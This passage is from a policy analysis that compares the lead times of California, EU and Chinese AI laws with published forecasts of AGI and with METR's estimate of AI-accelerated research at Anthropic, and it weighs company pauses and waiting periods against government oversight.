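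| AB 1405: auditor register | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 | 13 months |

Legislators added most of AB 1405's delay. Earlier versions of the bill required the register by 1 January 2027, as the amendments in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show, but legislators later postponed this deadline by two years. The order recovers just over half of that time.

A governor can hurry an agency by order but cannot change what the law requires of anyone else. AB 1405's ban on audits by unregistered people still begins on 1 January 2029, so auditors may be able to register for 13 months before they have to. The order creates no enforceable rights, so no one can sue the state for missing the earlier dates. Only the deadlines in the statutes are binding, and Becerra could drop the ones Newsom set.

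The order's deadline will also leave less time for consultation on SB 813. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must consider existing auditing standards. It can start before January, but the order's deadline falls only four months after the law takes effect, while the law's own deadline would have allowed a year.

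An urgency clause would have done little to speed up SB 813, though the Senate had the two-thirds majority needed to pass one. It approved the final text by 37 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and two-thirds would have been 27. The clause would have brought the law into effect 114 days sooner, but the agency's deadline would still have been 2028. For laws that give officials work to do, the deadline for that work matters more than the effective date. Even on the faster schedule, the first annual reports from accredited verifiers cannot be due before May 2028, because the law requires them only 12 months after accreditation.

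### Do fast laws have weaker definitions?

A common objection to all these shortcuts is that hurried laws contain bad definitions and end up in court. SB 53 looks like a good example, because legislators wrote it quickly and within a year its definition had failed to cover the most serious AI incident on record.

The details support the objection less well. Late amendments added the requirement that a loss of control cause death or injury, after the technology industry had lobbied for a weaker bill. A longer debate would have given opponents of the wider definition more time too. The length of the phase-in is a separate choice from the length of the debate, and a longer wait between signature and application would not have changed the statute's text.

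CIRCIA is evidence against the assumption that slower rulemaking produces clearer rules. More than four years after enactment, organisations preparing to comply still did not know exactly whom the final rule would cover. New York's extra time did not produce a better definition either. But the 2022 chip rule and China's draft on generative AI support the objection. A public comment period might well have exposed the gap in the chip rule that Nvidia used, and even a short consultation was enough to remove the Chinese draft's requirement that chatbots' output be "true and accurate".

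Outcomes were better where the mistake was easier to correct. The Commerce Department fixed its chip rule in about a year, and Chinese officials could adjust their tests company by company. California will need 8 to 17 months from the discovery of the problem, assuming legislators pass the fix in 2027. A legislature could keep SB 53's fast start and let an agency widen the definition of an incident within limits, subject to later approval by legislators. Companies would lose some of the certainty they gained when legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make rules, but the loss would be modest if the agency could change only what companies report and not how they build their models.

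The legal risk depends on a law's authority and scope rather than how quickly it was written. Critics argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act in 2023, but an election ended his order before any court ruled on it. In California, Moses expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement, because a Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws. That dispute is about whether states may regulate AI at all, so even a bill that took three years to write would face it. A bill limited to incident reporting gives opponents less to attack than one that lets the state shut down a model, which is another reason to pass the new definition separately.

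## How the lead times compare with forecasts of AI progress

California may need 8 to 17 months to fix its definition of an incident, and the EU took 24 months to go from enactment to enforcement powers. Whether that is too slow depends on when AI models become able to do the things governments want to be warned about. Published forecasts of that date differ by more than 20 years, partly because they cover different capabilities.

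### What each forecast is of

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He uses the term to mean an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

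Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is forecasting a more capable system, one with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. The Chinese news site The Paper (2026) noted that he had been saying three to five years earlier in the year.

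The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much stricter definition. The AI must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, said 2047. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

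| Forecaster | Capability | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | Cognitive tasks that most people can do | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel of superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

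Legg and the panel could both be right. An agent might match an ordinary office worker in 2027 and still take decades to beat the best lawyers, engineers and accountants at an acceptable price. Legg's milestone is probably more relevant to a reporting law, since an AI model does not have to excel at every profession to break into computer systems.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize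 difficulty until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months. If the same proportion held over longer periods, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years could stretch to nine, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hold.

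This record counts against the panel's late dates, and so does the panel's own short-range forecast. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But most of these misses concern tests with clear right answers. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and the panel's definition of AGI is closer to such economic effects than to a mathematics test.

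Most of the evidence on the current pace of AI progress comes from one company. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks, to late October 2026, and judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the faster pace held, as much progress would happen in a 24-month lead time as in four years at the earlier pace.

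The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

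Even so, the estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its timelines five days later, so its new forecast is not independent of METR's partly redacted findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the group's *AI 2027* scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

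### The chance that AI arrives first

A simple calculation puts the lead times and forecasts on the same scale. Suppose the chance of reaching some capability is the same in every month until it arrives, and the median wait is *m* years. The chance that it has not yet arrived then halves every *m* years, so the chance that it arrives within a lead time of *L* years is

1 − 2^(−*L*/*m*)

With a median wait of two years and a lead time of one year, the result is 1 − 2^(−1/2), or about 29%.

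| Lead time from enactment | Median wait 2 years | Median wait 5 years | Median wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 days (California, application date) | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 year (EU, application date) | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 years (EU, enforcement date) | 50% | 24% | 7% |

Hassabis's forecast falls near the two-year column, and the panel's near the 20-year column. Legg's falls to the left of the first column, because his 65% chance within about 13 months implies a median wait of roughly nine months. It also implies a 22% chance within 94 days.

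California's figure is a lower bound because it counts only the 94 days from signing to the date the law began to apply. Cal OES was still writing its operating procedures 315 days after the governor signed. China's interim measures applied after 36 days, which would give 3% in the first column, but the CAC did not publish test thresholds until months later.

Lead times also leave out the work before enactment and after the first report. Legislators have to draft and pass the law, and officials have to turn reports into decisions. Allowing a year for each gives much higher figures:

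| From the start of drafting to action on reports | Median wait 2 years | Median wait 5 years | Median wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years and 94 days | 54% | 27% | 8% |
| 3 years | 65% | 34% | 10% |
| 4 years | 75% | 43% | 13% |

One year for drafting is too low an estimate for the EU, which took three, and too high for California, where Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after it became a transparency bill. Nobody knows whether a year is enough time to act on reports.

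With a two-year median wait, choosing California's phase-in over the EU's two years cuts the risk that the capability arrives first from 50% to 9%, if only the lead time counts. If drafting and action count too, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, so the capability is more likely than not to arrive first even with the faster phase-in. A legislator who cannot choose between the three columns could weight them equally, which gives a risk of about 44% for the four-year process and 30% for the shortest.

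These totals apply to a law that nobody has begun to draft. The EU and California have already drafted their laws and phased them in, so if officials there need one more year to act on reports, the one-year figures of 29%, 13% and 3% apply instead.

#### If the chance rises over time

The weakest part of this calculation is the constant chance, which makes AI no more likely to reach the capability next year than it was last year. That is hard to believe if AI is speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she calls that extrapolation naive.

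If the monthly chance starts at zero and grows steadily, with the median wait still two years, short lead times carry less risk and long ones carry more. The exponent in the formula becomes −(*L*/*m*)². The risk falls from 9% to 1% over 94 days and from 29% to 16% over one year, but rises from 75% to 94% over four years. In that case, finishing early is worth more than the tables suggest.

The real chance could also fall for a while, for instance if companies ran short of chips or governments agreed on a slowdown. The formula also treats the date of the law and the date of the capability as unrelated, although legislators usually move faster after an incident.

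### Models released while governments prepared

Lead times look longer when measured by the number of frontier models released during them. That number depends on what qualifies as a frontier model, so the table counts only flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by public release date. Its figures are minimums.

| Regime and interval | Flagship models released | Count |
|---|---|---|
| China, promulgation to application (10 July – 15 August 2023) | Claude 2 | 1 |
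| California, signature to application (29 September 2025 – 1 January 2026) | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | 4, plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day of signature |
| EU, entry into force to application (1 August 2024 – 2 August 2025) | o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 | 7 |
| EU, entry into force to enforcement (1 August 2024 – 2 August 2026) | Those seven, GPT-5, the five named for California, and further models in 2026 | At least 13 by the end of 2025 |

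The three companies do not offer these models in mainland China, so the Chinese row gives some idea of the industry's pace but little idea of the CAC's workload.

New releases make officials' knowledge outdated, but they do not by themselves make a reporting law obsolete. A law that defines its scope by computing power automatically covers a new model if the developer used enough computing power. But an official who studied the leading models of August 2024 to prepare for enforcement in the EU would have been two or three generations behind by the time the Commission could demand a document.

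#### Models that nobody outside has seen

Release dates also make the authorities seem to keep up with AI better than they do, because companies use new models before they sell them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the recent acceleration in METR's data is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos.

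If a company uses a model in-house for six months before release, oversight has to be working six months before the forecast release date. If oversight takes two years to set up and the median forecast puts release two years away, those six months raise the risk that oversight starts too late from 50% to 58%. If the model helps to build its successor during that time, the deadline for overseeing the successor also comes earlier.

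The three regimes give authorities different amounts of information about this period. The notice that EU providers must send the Commission can arrive well before release, and California's summaries of risks from internal use may describe an in-house model. But China's authorities generally see nothing until the company files to launch a service.

Even evaluators with unusual access lag behind the models they assess. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date, a gap longer than California's entire phase-in.

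### What company pauses add

If governments cannot move faster, companies could slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January.

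Anthropic is delaying one training run while its research continues. The delay gives governments very little extra time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Three days is about 3% of California's 94-day phase-in and 0.4% of the EU's two years.

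Amodei also proposes a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily, and he suggests the law should require 60 to 90.

| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks, to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks, to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
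| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3½–5 months, to the same two milestones | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days, to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The last row comes from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

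A delay of 126 days would matter to a legislature because, with a two-year median wait, it would reduce the risk over a one-year lead time from 29% to 20%. A three-day delay would reduce it by about 0.2 percentage points. But a compulsory waiting period would itself require a law. Lifland's estimate for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he admits is generous. An ordinary California bill could not apply before January 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI research to be largely automated.

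Critics find the voluntary slowdown almost worthless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to easing off the accelerator near a cliff in thick fog. That criticism seems fair if the aim is to buy time for regulators. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique before anyone needs a longer wait. An urgency clause could bring California's repair bill forward by nine months without taking any research time from the companies.

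### Oversight that arrives late or covers only part

Legg's forecast suggests that oversight could still be useful if it starts after a capability arrives, which the tables treat as the deadline. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between late 2030 and late 2033. A law that legislators began drafting in January 2027 would lead to action on reports by about April 2029 at California's speed, or by January 2031 at the EU's. Both dates are after minimal AGI. California's is at least a year and a half before full AGI, but the EU's could come slightly too late if full AGI arrives in late 2030.

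Hassabis, whom the Paper quotes as predicting a century's worth of change in a decade, also expects a long transition by this standard. An authority that began work in the third year of that decade would still be useful for the remaining seven, and incident reports might be more valuable then because more organisations would rely on the models. Kapoor and colleagues, who think institutions will adopt AI gradually, have even more reason to want an oversight system finished, even if it is late.

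The argument fails if the transition is short. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives one year after coding is fully automated. An authority that started work two years after coding was automated would have missed the transition. Its staff might be reading reports written largely by AI about events that no person at the company fully understood.

Partial oversight can begin much sooner and may need few resources. At Anthropic, METR produced its assessment in 11 weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and no legal powers. Cal OES, by comparison, asked for two posts. METR's staff are specialists and Anthropic invited them in, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a lack of access or expertise limits an authority more than a lack of staff. California's law gives Cal OES no right to the interviews or internal data that METR relied on.

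Lifland similarly supports letting a government block the release or internal use of a model, despite seeing "many huge problems" with this power. He thinks the science of assessing risk is too immature to avoid contested judgements, but that the alternative is to trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

Hassabis, by contrast, opposes hasty legislation, saying that the wrong regulation is worse than none. His objection is stronger against rules on how companies build models than against a duty to report. A reporting duty can still do harm, because if officials receive a steady flow of reports they cannot check, legislators may wrongly believe that someone is overseeing the companies.

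Agencies might also use AI to work faster. AI could compare safety frameworks, identify changes between quarterly summaries, or draft questions for a developer. METR, an outside evaluator, has already used AI in its work, mostly to analyse data, with tokens that Anthropic supplied. A public authority would have to keep confidential reports secure and decide whether it could trust a developer's model to assess that developer.

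Faster reading would not have shortened the delays so far by much, because the EU was waiting for a date set by statute and California's repair bill needs a vote. The companies may also gain more from AI than the authorities do, because they have stronger, unreleased models and far more computing power to run them.

### What would decide between these views

Better evidence about three intervals would narrow the disagreement:

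- **From automated research to wider capabilities.** METR could repeat its assessment at Anthropic and carry out the same one at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the speed-up stays near 1.4 when all developers count, a transition of several years becomes more plausible. If it keeps rising, the case for relying on a late system becomes much weaker.
- **From first internal use to public release.** Companies know these dates, and California's internal-use risk summaries could include them. A gap of a few weeks would make release a tolerable trigger for reporting. A gap of many months would mean that filing before launch, as in China, comes too late for the most serious risks.
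- **From report to decision.** The Commission could publish the dates on which it received a report, first questioned the company and decided what to do. Those dates would show whether the extra year in the second table is realistic, and whether AI tools shorten it.

Effects on employment and GDP would also help, but they will come late. If AI first transforms research inside a few companies, economic statistics could look ordinary until after the period when officials most needed the reports.
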